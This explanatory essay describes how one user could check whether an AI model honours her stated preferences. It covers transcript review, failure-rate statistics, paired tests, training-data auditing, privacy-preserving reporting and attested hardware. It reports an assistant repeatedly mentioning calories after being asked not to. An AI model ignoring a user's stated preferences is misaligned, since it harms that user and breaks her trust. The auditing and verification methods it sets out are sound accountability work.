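Ines can use her exported conversations to check whether the assistant honoured her request, which the memory page can't show. The ChatGPT exports that Dash and colleagues studied contained the users' messages and the assistant's answers, with the time of each message and the model in use. Ines could compare her January request with every later answer about food or exercise and see which ones broke it. Searching for "calorie" would find the curry recipe in seconds, but she would have to read the conversations to catch "a lighter option". The timestamps would give her a date for each of the six failures.

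The dates might help to explain the improvement, because those exports attached each saved memory to the conversation that had produced it. If Ines found that ChatGPT had saved her request only after the tenth occasion, that would plausibly explain why the failures became rare. If it had saved the request in January, the early failures must have had another cause, such as poor retrieval. A change of model partway through the year could also explain the improvement. The newer background process may be harder to trace, because it rewrites its summary from many conversations at once. Anthropic includes all of Claude's memory data in its exports, so a user could at least compare copies downloaded at different times.

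An export can still be incomplete. It won't contain conversations that Ines has permanently deleted, and following OpenAI's instructions for removing information from memory deletes some of the evidence. Claude doesn't save incognito chats to a user's history. If the transcript also omits the memory text, Ines could prove that the assistant didn't follow her request, but she couldn't tell whether it had lost the request or ignored it.

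The more practical objection is that Ines would need to find the 40 relevant conversations among all the others and read the remarks she had asked not to see. Software could do some of this for her. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Promptile*, built a system that reads a user's exported chats, identifies how the user likes the assistant to work, and checks the replies and reactions that followed.

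It is meant to help people reuse instructions that have worked, so it would need changes before it could look for broken requests. It keeps instructions that are clear, that have proved effective or that the user has refined over time, and filters out weak or unstable ones. Ines made her request once, and the assistant broke it on half of the first ten occasions, so the system might discard the request as unreliable. In a preliminary study of 1,445 prompts from nine people, Wan and colleagues found that follow-up instructions often made sense only next to the answer they referred to. A tool for checking requests would therefore need whole conversations, so Ines would have to trust it with everything in her export.

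Donating an export involves the same kind of trust, but it lets outside researchers follow one person from a request in January to an answer in March, which aggregate analysis doesn't do. Dash and colleagues used donated files to study what ChatGPT stored, but researchers could also use them to measure how often it honoured what users had asked for. The results might not hold for everyone, because they would cover only people who had agreed to share their chats and, in that study, had held at least 100 conversations. Each donor could still get an answer about their own case.

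An export covers only Ines's past conversations. If the company replaced the model last week, her record of 34 in 40 mostly reflects the old model. She would have to ask the new one about dinner to find out how it responds to her request.

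## Testing an assistant's behaviour for one user

Ines can study her assistant's behaviour by reviewing her past conversations or by holding new ones as a test. A test can also show whether her stored request changes the answers.

### Reviewing the transcripts

She first has to find the conversations in which her request applied. Suppose there are 40 of them among the 400 in her export. A search for words like "recipe", "dinner" and "running" would find most of the 40, and a model could find others by checking each conversation for any discussion of food, exercise or bodies. She should also search the remaining conversations for the forbidden subject, because her request applied in any conversation where the assistant breached it.

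Then someone has to judge each one. If Ines does it herself, she might get stricter or more lenient over time, so she could judge a few conversations twice, a week apart, to see how consistent she is. Alternatively, a model on her own computer could judge them without sending her chats to anyone. A model small enough to run there will probably make more mistakes than the largest ones, so she should tell it how to treat hard cases such as "a lighter option" and her father's hospital meals.

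Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the conversations in which the assistant honoured Ines's preference. If the assistant had honoured it in all 40, the judge would still flag about 2, and there would be only a 13% chance that it flagged none. The assistant actually honoured it in 34 and breached it in 6, so the judge would wrongly flag about 2 of the 34. If the judge also catches 90% of breaches, it would find about 5 of the 6, leaving Ines with about 7 conversations to read instead of 40.

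Reading those 7 would identify the false alarms but not the missed breach, so she should also read a few that the judge passed. Finding the occasions first matters because, if the judge had checked all 400 conversations with the same false alarm rate, it would have raised about 20 false alarms, and most of its flags would have been wrong.

### What 40 conversations can show

If Ines has judged all 40 correctly, the assistant went against her request six times, with no margin of error. She needs statistics only to estimate how likely it is to do so again.

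An assistant that honours a user's "never" on 40 out of 40 occasions could still have a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. If the chance of failure each time were p, the chance of no failures in 40 occasions would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will continue to honour the preference. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 299 occasions without a failure, or more than seven years at 40 a year.

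Ines's own record gives these intervals:

| Occasions | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 6 | 15% | 6% to 30% |
| First 10 | 5 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Last 30 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 17% |

For all 40, the lower end is the failure rate at which six or more failures would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

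The calculation assumes that the risk of failure was the same on all 40 occasions, which is hard to believe. If the six failures had fallen at random, five or more would have landed in the first ten occasions only about once in 500 times. This evidence is a little weaker if she chose to split the record after ten because she had seen where the failures were. The last 30 occasions are probably a better guide to her next conversation, but they are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from almost zero to one in six.

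### Borrowing from other users

Hospital death rates show the same problem with small samples. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) re-analysed death rates at 152 English NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They found that rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as would happen by chance. A small trust can therefore have the lowest or highest death rate in the country mainly because it treats fewer patients.

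Partial pooling steadies such figures by moving each one towards the overall average, and moving it further when the sample is small. *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* uses a method of this kind to correct for chance variation at hospitals with few cases.

Suppose the company knows that its assistant honours preferences 95% of the time on average, and describes how this rate varies among users with a distribution called Beta(19,1). In effect, this gives every user a starting record of 20 imaginary occasions, of which the assistant honoured 19. After n real occasions, h of them honoured, the estimate is

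(19 + h) ÷ (20 + n).

The assistant honoured Ines's preferences on five of the first ten occasions, or 50%. Adding the imaginary record, 19 honoured out of 20, raises the estimate to 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. After all 40 occasions, adding it raises the estimate only from 85% to 88%, because her own record now outweighs it.

Pooling helps most users. If the assistant fails someone on one of their first two occasions, their own record gives a success rate of 50%. The pooled estimate is 91%, which is probably closer to what they can expect.

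Ines may not be like most users. If the assistant never saved her request, its success with other people is irrelevant to her, and anyone relying on the 80% estimate would mistake a serious fault for bad luck. How far to pull her figure towards the average should depend on how much users differ, which the average doesn't show. A Beta(1.9, 0.1) prior also has an average of 95%, but it describes a population where most users have nearly perfect records and a few have very bad ones. This prior adds only two imaginary occasions, so the same ten conversations give an estimate of 57.5%.

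A company would therefore need to know how failures are distributed across users before it could sensibly pool their records. Even then, a pooled estimate only predicts what will happen on future occasions.

### A trial with one participant

Ines could make the same request with and without her stored preference and compare the answers. This would help her tell whether the assistant followed the preference or matched it by chance, which she can't tell from a transcript.

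Doctors have argued for two centuries about what group statistics mean for an individual patient, according to Chalmers, Smeeth and Goldacre (2019) in *Personalised Medicine Using N-of-1 Trials*. Medicine has a design for testing a treatment on one patient, called an n-of-1 trial, in which the patient switches back and forth between the treatment and an alternative several times, usually in random order. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* reports a series of these trials in people who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Over a year, each person took a statin for three two-month periods and a placebo for three, without knowing which was which.

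*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* describes a similar trial, in which the side effects came mostly from taking a tablet, whether or not it contained a statin. Half of the 60 participants were back on statins six months after the trial was due to end, having discussed their own results with a doctor and nurse. An average from other patients might not have persuaded them to restart.

Ines could write ten ordinary requests in which calories tend to come up, and make each one twice with her preference in memory and twice without. She needs to repeat them because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a calorie count one time and not the next. Say calories or weight come up in 12 of the 20 answers without the preference and 2 of the 20 with it. If the preference made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur only about once in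 900 times. (This is a rough figure, because answers to the same request tend to be alike.)

She could then be confident that the assistant was using her preference but still wasn't following it reliably. If neither set of answers had mentioned calories, she would have learned nothing about the preference, because the requests were too easy.

*N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with these trials that also apply to testing assistants, including carryover, when the effects of one treatment last into the next period. Doctors often leave a gap between treatments to prevent it. Ines should keep her test conversations out of the assistant's memory, because it might otherwise conclude from 40 requests about food that she was now interested in calories.

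Changes over time can also look like effects of the preference. If she ran all the tests with the preference on Monday and all the others on Friday, and the company updated the model on Wednesday, she couldn't separate the update's effect from the preference's. Running the tests in random order prevents this. Whoever judges the answers also shouldn't know which ones were produced with the preference, since knowing could influence how they read an ambiguous phrase.

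The hardest part may be removing only the preference. If Ines turns memory off, the assistant also loses access to everything else stored about her, so its recipes may change for other reasons. Deleting only the entry for that preference would make the comparison fairer, but she would have to put it back afterwards, and the request might still be stored somewhere she can't see.

### ConMem

Developers can avoid that difficulty because they control exactly what the model receives. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses paired answers to decide whether an assistant should keep a memory.

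For each candidate memory, a model writes three requests that the user might make in future. The memory should help with the first and be irrelevant to the second. In the third, something has changed that could make the memory misleading, such as who the request is for. For Ines's preference, these might be a request for a curry recipe, a question about a spreadsheet and a question about her father's hospital meals.

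ConMem tests a memory by having the assistant answer each request once with it and once without it. A model judge then picks the better answer. The judge can read the user's earlier conversations, but it isn't shown the memory or told which answer used it. Another model is shown the memory and assesses whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. ConMem adds points for useful changes that also made the answer better, and subtracts points for unnecessary or risky ones. It keeps the memory if the total is positive and rejects it if the total is negative. If the total is zero, a further model decides.

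Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,079 memories that real users had marked as worth keeping or not, though a model had invented the conversations behind them. ConMem agreed with the users 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 72% it would have reached by keeping everything. It kept 89% of the memories that users wanted to keep, but rejected only 39% of those they didn't. It rejected 55% of the unwanted memories when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the original model, Qwen3.8-Max, so better models seem to help.

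ConMem most often missed mistakes in which the assistant would apply a memory in the wrong context. It rejected only 4 of the 31 memories that users had rejected for this reason. For Ines, a mistake of this kind would be the assistant refusing to discuss her father's meals.

A paired test needs to do more than pick the better answer, because two answers to the same request can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to memory. In one experiment, the team removed the model that checks whether the memory caused the difference, and agreement with users fell from 75% to 55%. Ines's test accounts for these unrelated differences by repeating each request, whereas ConMem uses one answer per condition and so can't estimate how often an assistant would fail.

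### Preferences that leave no trace in the answers

If Ines has opted out of training on her chats, neither a transcript review nor a paired test can show whether the company complied. She would have to look for signs of her chats in a later model, a method called data-use auditing.

Language models tend to give higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they weren't. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) looks for this effect using the probability that the model gives to each word or piece of a word. According to the paper, the evidence is usually weak and spread over several documents. The method also needs comparable documents that were definitely not in the training data. Ines would need chats that the company hadn't trained on, and she has no way to be sure that any chat meets that condition.

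Without such a comparison, nobody can say how often the test would wrongly show that a company had trained on a user's chats. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes a way to fix this by planting a random string in advance. Ines could generate 100 random strings, pick one at random, paste it into her chats and keep the other 99 private. If the model had never trained on her chats, her string would be no more likely to rank first than any of the others, so it would do so only 1% of the time.

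*RepoMark* (2025) describes another design, in which the owner of some computer code releases one version of each file and keeps another private. Ines could do the same with her messages by writing two versions of each and choosing at random which to send. A model that wasn't trained on them would assign the sent version a higher probability about half the time. With 4 messages, all 4 sent versions would get the higher probability by chance one time in 16. With 40 messages, at least 26 sent versions would have to get the higher probability before chance became an unlikely explanation.

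How well planted marks work depends on the stage of training. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) tested marks made of invisible characters in fine-tuning data. Each mark has two parts, and an auditor gives the model the first part to see whether it produces the second. With 40 to 60 marked documents among 1,000, the test detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%) and raised no false alarms in more than 100,000 attempts. But with only a few marked documents, the models almost never produced the second part. A company that knew about the marks could also strip out the invisible characters.

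Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They could reliably detect random-looking strings in the training data of BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model, if a string occurred at least 90 times. They also found that such strings become harder to detect as the training data grows, unless the model grows too.

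Companies also use reinforcement learning to train models on users' ratings of answers, and random strings hardly work for detecting this training. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tests a behavioural marker instead. An auditor uploads documents that contain a rare trigger, asks the assistant to add an odd signature to its answers, and gives it good ratings when it does. If the company trains on those documents, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the signature when the trigger appears.

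The audit was tested on 100 small models trained to answer questions, half of them in breach of a promise not to use the documents. It caught 67% of the models trained in breach of the promise, at a setting that wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 33% to 77%. If one company in twenty broke its promise, about three-quarters of the accusations at this setting would be false.

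The marked conversations made up 1% of the training data, and the signal collapsed when their share fell below 0.1%. In a training set of 144,000 interactions, a size that Chen and colleagues give as typical, 1% means 1,440 marked conversations. If Ines marked all 40 of hers, they would make up 0.03%.

One ordinary user probably can't detect whether a company trained on her chats, and finding no sign of it would be very weak evidence that the company hadn't. A large group of users could plant enough marks in their chats to detect a company that ignored everyone's opt-out, but they would probably still miss a fault that affected only Ines's account.

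### What Mozilla's volunteers learned about YouTube

Outside researchers have already used volunteers' data to test whether a company's controls work. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) examined whether people could stop unwanted recommendations on YouTube, using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox.

The extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. In a control group, the button did nothing. The researchers then counted bad recommendations, meaning videos too similar to one the volunteer had already rejected. These made up about 2.3% of recommendations in the control group.

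Engadget reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the bad recommendations, while removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. After volunteers blocked a channel, about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from it, compared with 0.4% in the control group.

This is good evidence that the controls are weak, because random assignment makes the groups comparable. But it doesn't show how well the button worked for any one volunteer. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* pooled all the recommendations within each group. It also reports that calculating a rate for each participant first made no meaningful difference to the findings, so pooling was reasonable for the study's purpose.

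Giving volunteers their own figures wouldn't have been enough either. Each person stayed in one group, so nobody could know how many bad recommendations they would have received if the button had done something else. An n-of-1 version could have randomised whether each press sent the signal, but the 6,147 people who used the button rejected only about five videos each, too few for a useful comparison within one person. The volunteers also didn't judge the results. Research assistants labelled 44,434 pairs of videos and a model labelled the rest, so a volunteer might have disagreed about which recommendations were bad.

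### Cost, burden and model updates

A thorough test takes a lot of computing. ConMem needs at least 14 model calls for each memory, which take nearly six minutes in total, although many can run at the same time. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, Ines would need 299 answers with no breaches. At ConMem's average of about 21 seconds per answer, generating them would take an hour and three-quarters, and judging them would take roughly as long again. A program could do all this overnight, but repeating it for every preference of every user would be expensive.

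The demands on the user may matter more. De Carvalho and colleagues point out that repeated measurements give an n-of-1 trial more statistical power but also add to the burden on the participant. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* says doctors haven't widely adopted these trials, and suggests one reason may be a lack of evidence that they improve outcomes. Most users won't run a controlled experiment on their assistant, and those who do may not be typical.

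The test could be upsetting as well as tedious for Ines, because half of it involves removing her preference and asking for answers likely to mention calories. If she is recovering from an eating disorder, a program should run the test and show her only the number of breaches in each condition. She should also be careful about who can ask her assistant questions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that outsiders can infer parts of a user's hidden profile from how a personalized assistant behaves.

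Her results apply to the assistant as it was on the day of the test, and a change to the memory system could make them out of date as easily as a new model could. She should record the date, the model and her memory settings, and keep the requests so she can repeat the test. After an update, she could start with the 20 requests that include her preference. Two or three breaches would show that the assistant still wasn't honouring it, but if there were none, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

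## Reporting on everyone while each person can check

Ines can test whether her assistant honours her preferences, but the public learns nothing from her test. A published success rate informs the public but doesn't tell Ines whether her own preferences were honoured. Election designers have long worked on systems that let each voter check that their vote was counted and let the public check the total, without revealing how any particular person voted.

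### How voters can check a secret ballot

In *Secrecy and Verifiability*, Keeler and Smyth (2026) distinguish two kinds of check. Individual verifiability lets voters check that the system collected their own ballots. Universal verifiability lets anyone check that the result matches the collected ballots. Publishing everyone's name and vote would provide both but end ballot secrecy.

End-to-end verifiable voting avoids this problem by publishing encrypted votes. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) describes how the machine encrypts the voter's choice and gives her a receipt. The election authority then posts the encrypted vote on a public list, where she can look for the entry that matches her receipt.

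A voter can't read her encrypted vote, so she also needs evidence that the machine encrypted what she chose. In one method, she has the machine encrypt several ballots and casts only one. The machine must then reveal what is in the others, and it can't predict which one she will cast. If a machine falsified 1% of its ballots, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

Some kinds of encryption let officials add encrypted numbers, so they can count the votes without decrypting any individual ballot. In a small example from Keeler and Smyth, a ballot containing the number 2 becomes the pair (10, 12) and a ballot containing 1 becomes (20, 11). Multiplying the pairs and keeping the remainders after division by 23 gives (16, 17), which decrypts to the sum, 3. The officials decrypt only the final total and publish a mathematical proof that it is correct, which anyone can check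 with software they trust. Someone with the whole key could decrypt individual ballots, so a system can split the key among, say, five trustees and require any three to cooperate to decrypt anything.

An AI company could use this structure. Each user would see her own result and could check that the company had counted it, and anyone could recalculate the total. But three features of elections don't apply here.

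A ballot has one correct record, and the voter knows what it is. Benaloh and colleagues point out that errors in counting don't come from ambiguous interpretations. But whether "a lighter option" breaks Ines's request is a matter of interpretation, so a proof that the company added up its verdicts correctly wouldn't show that the verdicts were right.

Elections also need only a small share of voters to check their ballots, because it usually takes many false ballots to change a result. If a machine falsified only Ines's ballot, 300 challenges by other voters would probably not detect it. With stated preferences, each user's case matters in itself, so one user's check can't replace another's.

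Some voting systems aim for receipt-freeness, which means that voters can't prove to anyone else how they voted. Otherwise people could sell their votes or be threatened over them. Ines, however, may want proof of a breach to support a complaint. But a controlling partner could demand to see it, so she should be able to choose not to keep such proof.

### One randomized answer from each user

The following design is a proposal, though its parts exist. A program on Ines's device reads her exported conversations, finds the occasions when her request applied and marks each one as honoured or broken. It shows her the results, 34 honoured and 6 broken, and she corrects any she disagrees with. The program then reduces the record to a yes or no answer to the question "Did the assistant break any of your stated preferences this year?"

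Before sending the answer, the program randomizes it. *Randomized response* is an old survey technique that Warner introduced in 1965 to let people answer sensitive questions with plausible deniability, as *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) explains. The program sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability q = 1 − p. To satisfy differential privacy with a given ε, even against the company that collects the answers, it sets

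p = e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 1, p is 0.731 and q is 0.269. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) proves that no other method of disguising yes-or-no answers gives better estimates at the same ε.

Now suppose 100,000 users take part and the assistant has broken a preference for 5% of them. The expected share of "yes" answers is

0.05 × 0.731 + 0.95 × 0.269 = 0.292,

or about 29,200 answers, most of them false. The company knows how often the program lies, so it can correct for this:

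estimate = (share of "yes" − q) ÷ (p − q) = (0.292 − 0.269) ÷ 0.462 = 0.05.

The randomness leaves some error. The standard error of the estimate is

√(pq ÷ n) ÷ (p − q) = √(0.1966 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 0.462 = 0.0030,

or 0.30 percentage points. At 95% confidence the error is 1.96 times as large, so the published figure would be 5% give or take about 0.6 points. With 10,000 users the margin would be 1.9 points, and with 1,000 it would be 5.9, which is too wide to be useful. A company that wanted separate figures for ten kinds of preference would have to divide its users into ten groups, or ask each user several questions and weaken their privacy.

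Ines's device has a 73% chance of sending "yes". Anyone who sees a "yes" from her and knows only the 5% rate should put the chance that the assistant broke one of her preferences at 12.5%, or at 1.9% after a "no". She knows the true answer, because the program randomized only the copy it sent. She should send it only once, because if her device drew a new random answer every month and the truth stayed the same, someone who took the majority of twelve answers would be right more than nine times in ten.

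The answers are already disguised, so the company could post them on a public list under pseudonyms. Ines could check that her answer was there, and anyone could repeat the calculation, so the design would offer both kinds of verifiability.

The estimate would still be open to fraud. About 8,600 invented accounts that always sent "no" would bring it down from 5% to zero, so somebody independent would have to confirm that the accounts belonged to real users. The judge's false alarms would also produce a false "yes" for many users whose preferences were always honoured, unless they reviewed the flags. And since a "yes" could mean one breach or six, as in Ines's case, the result would measure the share of users affected but not how badly the assistant had treated them.

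### What attested hardware adds

Many phones can't run a good judge. Ines could send her conversations to a more powerful computer, but then she would have to trust its owner. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how outsiders can check what is running inside, a process called attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and its settings, then signs it together with a fresh challenge from whoever is asking, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.

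Google already uses this approach to study an AI feature in Recorder, its app for Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system, which covers users who have agreed to help improve the app. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that a public log includes both the key service's software and the policy. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and Google receives only noisy totals.

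Developers can ask the model other questions, such as whether the user is frustrated. They could similarly ask whether the assistant honoured this user's request, but Google's system would need several changes before it could answer that question for Ines.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model processes each upload separately, so Ines's phone would have to send the January request and the March conversation in one upload. The privacy guarantee also applies to each upload, so it covers a whole user only if each device uploads once in the relevant period. Google was working on a way to regroup uploads by user. The system sends no result back to the device, so a version for Ines would have to return her verdict in a form that only her device could decrypt.

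The policy fixes the program that adds the noise but not the judge model's prompt, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model is asked. Outsiders can therefore verify that the totals are private without knowing exactly what the model was counting. When the totals concern preferences, the policy should also specify the model and its prompt. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, propose a system that would provide tamper-resistant evidence of what a model had computed.

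Even then, the evidence would identify the judge but not show that its verdicts were right. To find that out, someone would have to test the judge on conversations that users had labelled themselves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests of AI models inside sealed hardware and publishing signed results, so that users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The same method could let Ines check that a published error rate belongs to the judge that read her chats.

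Batch size and model size are also constraints. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's production system ran only on ordinary processors, handled up to about 100,000 inputs per batch and couldn't yet scale to models with more than 20 billion parameters. Judging 40 occasions for each of 100,000 users would take about 40 batches, and the model may be too small to judge hard cases well.

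OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system closer to what Ines needs, though it is designed to detect misuse. It looks across several related interactions, which is also necessary for comparing January with March. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing the system with early business customers. A version for stated preferences could send Ines the details of each breach and the company only a count.

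### How far to trust the hardware

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail, which defeats the protections in sealed hardware from all three major chipmakers. The attacker inserts a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and takes control of the operating system's core. A distant hacker would struggle to do this, but the company that owns the servers could do it easily, and Ines is trying to avoid having to trust that company.

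Software inside the hardware can also be faulty. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews recent breaches at two services that answer prompts inside sealed hardware. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the other was running software with a security flaw. Attestation can show which code is running, but somebody competent still has to read that code, and Miller found that professional audits were rare.

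Google has reduced its dependence on the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a method that adds up encrypted messages from phones, much as officials add up encrypted votes, so that no server decrypts an individual message. Each phone needs to send only one message. Google plans to use the method for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content.

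This would suit the yes-or-no design well. The program could send Ines's true answer in encrypted form, and the system would add noise once, to the total. With ε = 1, that noise could be as small as three users either way, or 0.003 percentage points for 100,000 users, compared with 0.6 when every device randomizes its own answer. However, the system would be more complicated, and fewer people could check it for themselves.

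Software can examine the evidence for ordinary users. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe a journal app that does this, sold by sol pbc, the small company they work for. Before sending any text to the company's sealed server, the app checks signed evidence from the server's processor and graphics chip. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

Attested hardware might also help show that a company honoured the request "Do not train on my chats", which no transcript can show. If an assistant ran entirely inside sealed hardware, and the published code gave no other program access to the chats, the company couldn't train on them without breaking the seal or changing the code. Some providers already offer this kind of evidence that they don't keep users' data. Like the opt-out filter, this evidence would cover Ines along with everyone else.

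### Cheaper steps

A company needn't build any of this to improve on a single average. The table compares the two designs above with four simpler measures.

| Method | Whom users must trust | Main cost | Preferences covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized answers from devices | The judge's makers; whoever verifies accounts | A capable model on each device | Those a judge can check in chats | Proposal |
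| Judging in attested hardware | Chip makers; people who review the code | Special servers and audits | The same, and perhaps training opt-outs | In use for other questions |
| Results per user | The company | Linking and judging each user's chats | Those a judge can check in chats | In use for other topics |
| Panel of consenting users | The researchers | Recruitment and careful review | The same, plus matters of taste if members judge | In use for other questions |
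| Interviews linked to usage | The company | Participants' time | Any whose failure the user notices | Permitted, but not designed for this |
| Signed records of loaded preferences | The signer, or attested hardware | A record for every answer | Those the model receives as text | Proposal |

A company could publish the success rate for its worst-served 10% of users, alongside the number of users with no failures, one failure and so on. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 users, 20 occasions each and an average success rate of 95%, the rate for this group would be 95% if every user had one failure, about 85% if failures were random, and 50% if the assistant had failed 500 users every time. Readers need the 85% figure for comparison because some users would do worse than others by chance alone.

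The company should report the average for the whole worst-served tenth of users, not just the figure at the boundary of that group. In the case with 500 badly served users, 95% of people had no failures, so the user at the boundary would have a perfect record. A company might still publish the boundary figure because Google's system can already calculate such figures privately. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress show that a company can count people as well as messages, but outsiders would have to trust the company's result.

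Some users will share their data for research, as Mozilla's YouTube volunteers and the people who donated their ChatGPT exports have shown. Members of a standing panel could each get a personal report and decide doubtful cases themselves, such as whether an answer was blunt enough.

Each panel member also provides more information than a randomized answer does. If 1,000 randomly chosen members took part and the assistant had failed 5% of them, the estimate would be accurate to about 1.4 percentage points either way. Matching that accuracy would take around 20,000 randomized answers. But people who agree to hand over their chats probably differ from those who refuse, and someone who has asked an assistant not to mention her weight may be especially reluctant. Ines would also learn nothing about her own case unless she joined.

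Anthropic runs research interviews through Claude with users of its Free, Pro and Max plans. According to its privacy page, Anthropic may combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude, and may analyse repeat interviews together. Staff who need the responses for their work can read them.

An interviewer could ask Ines whether Claude had done anything she had asked it not to do, and whether that had become rarer since the spring. Her answers would provide her own judgement, which the logs lack, and would cover preferences about tone that a model judge might misread. But she couldn't report breaches she hadn't noticed. A summary of her usage probably wouldn't reveal them either, since it might record only that she often asks for recipes. Anthropic says it may email participants the published findings, but it doesn't promise a report on how Claude treated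 them.

**Signed records.** When an assistant breaks a request, Ines usually can't tell whether the memory system lost it or the model ignored it. She could find out from a signed record, which the company would issue with each answer. It would list the date, the model and the preferences passed to the model, and its digital signature would expose any later change. The record for the curry recipe would show whether her request had reached the model.

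Nothing quite like this seems to exist. ChatGPT's list of sources comes close, but it may be incomplete. OPAQUE (2026), which sells secure computing for AI, has announced TRACE, a standard for hardware-backed records of which software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. The announcement doesn't mention users' preferences, but a similar record could include them.

A signature proves only that the signer issued the statement, and a company could sign a false one. The record would be more convincing if attested hardware produced it as the model received the text. Benaloh and colleagues warn of a related weakness in voting receipts, where a dishonest machine could print invalid signatures for votes it meant to discard and make the voters look like liars later. Ines's app should therefore check each signature when the answer arrives, while she can still object. It should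 also keep the records on her device, so that the company doesn't hold an archive of sensitive requests.
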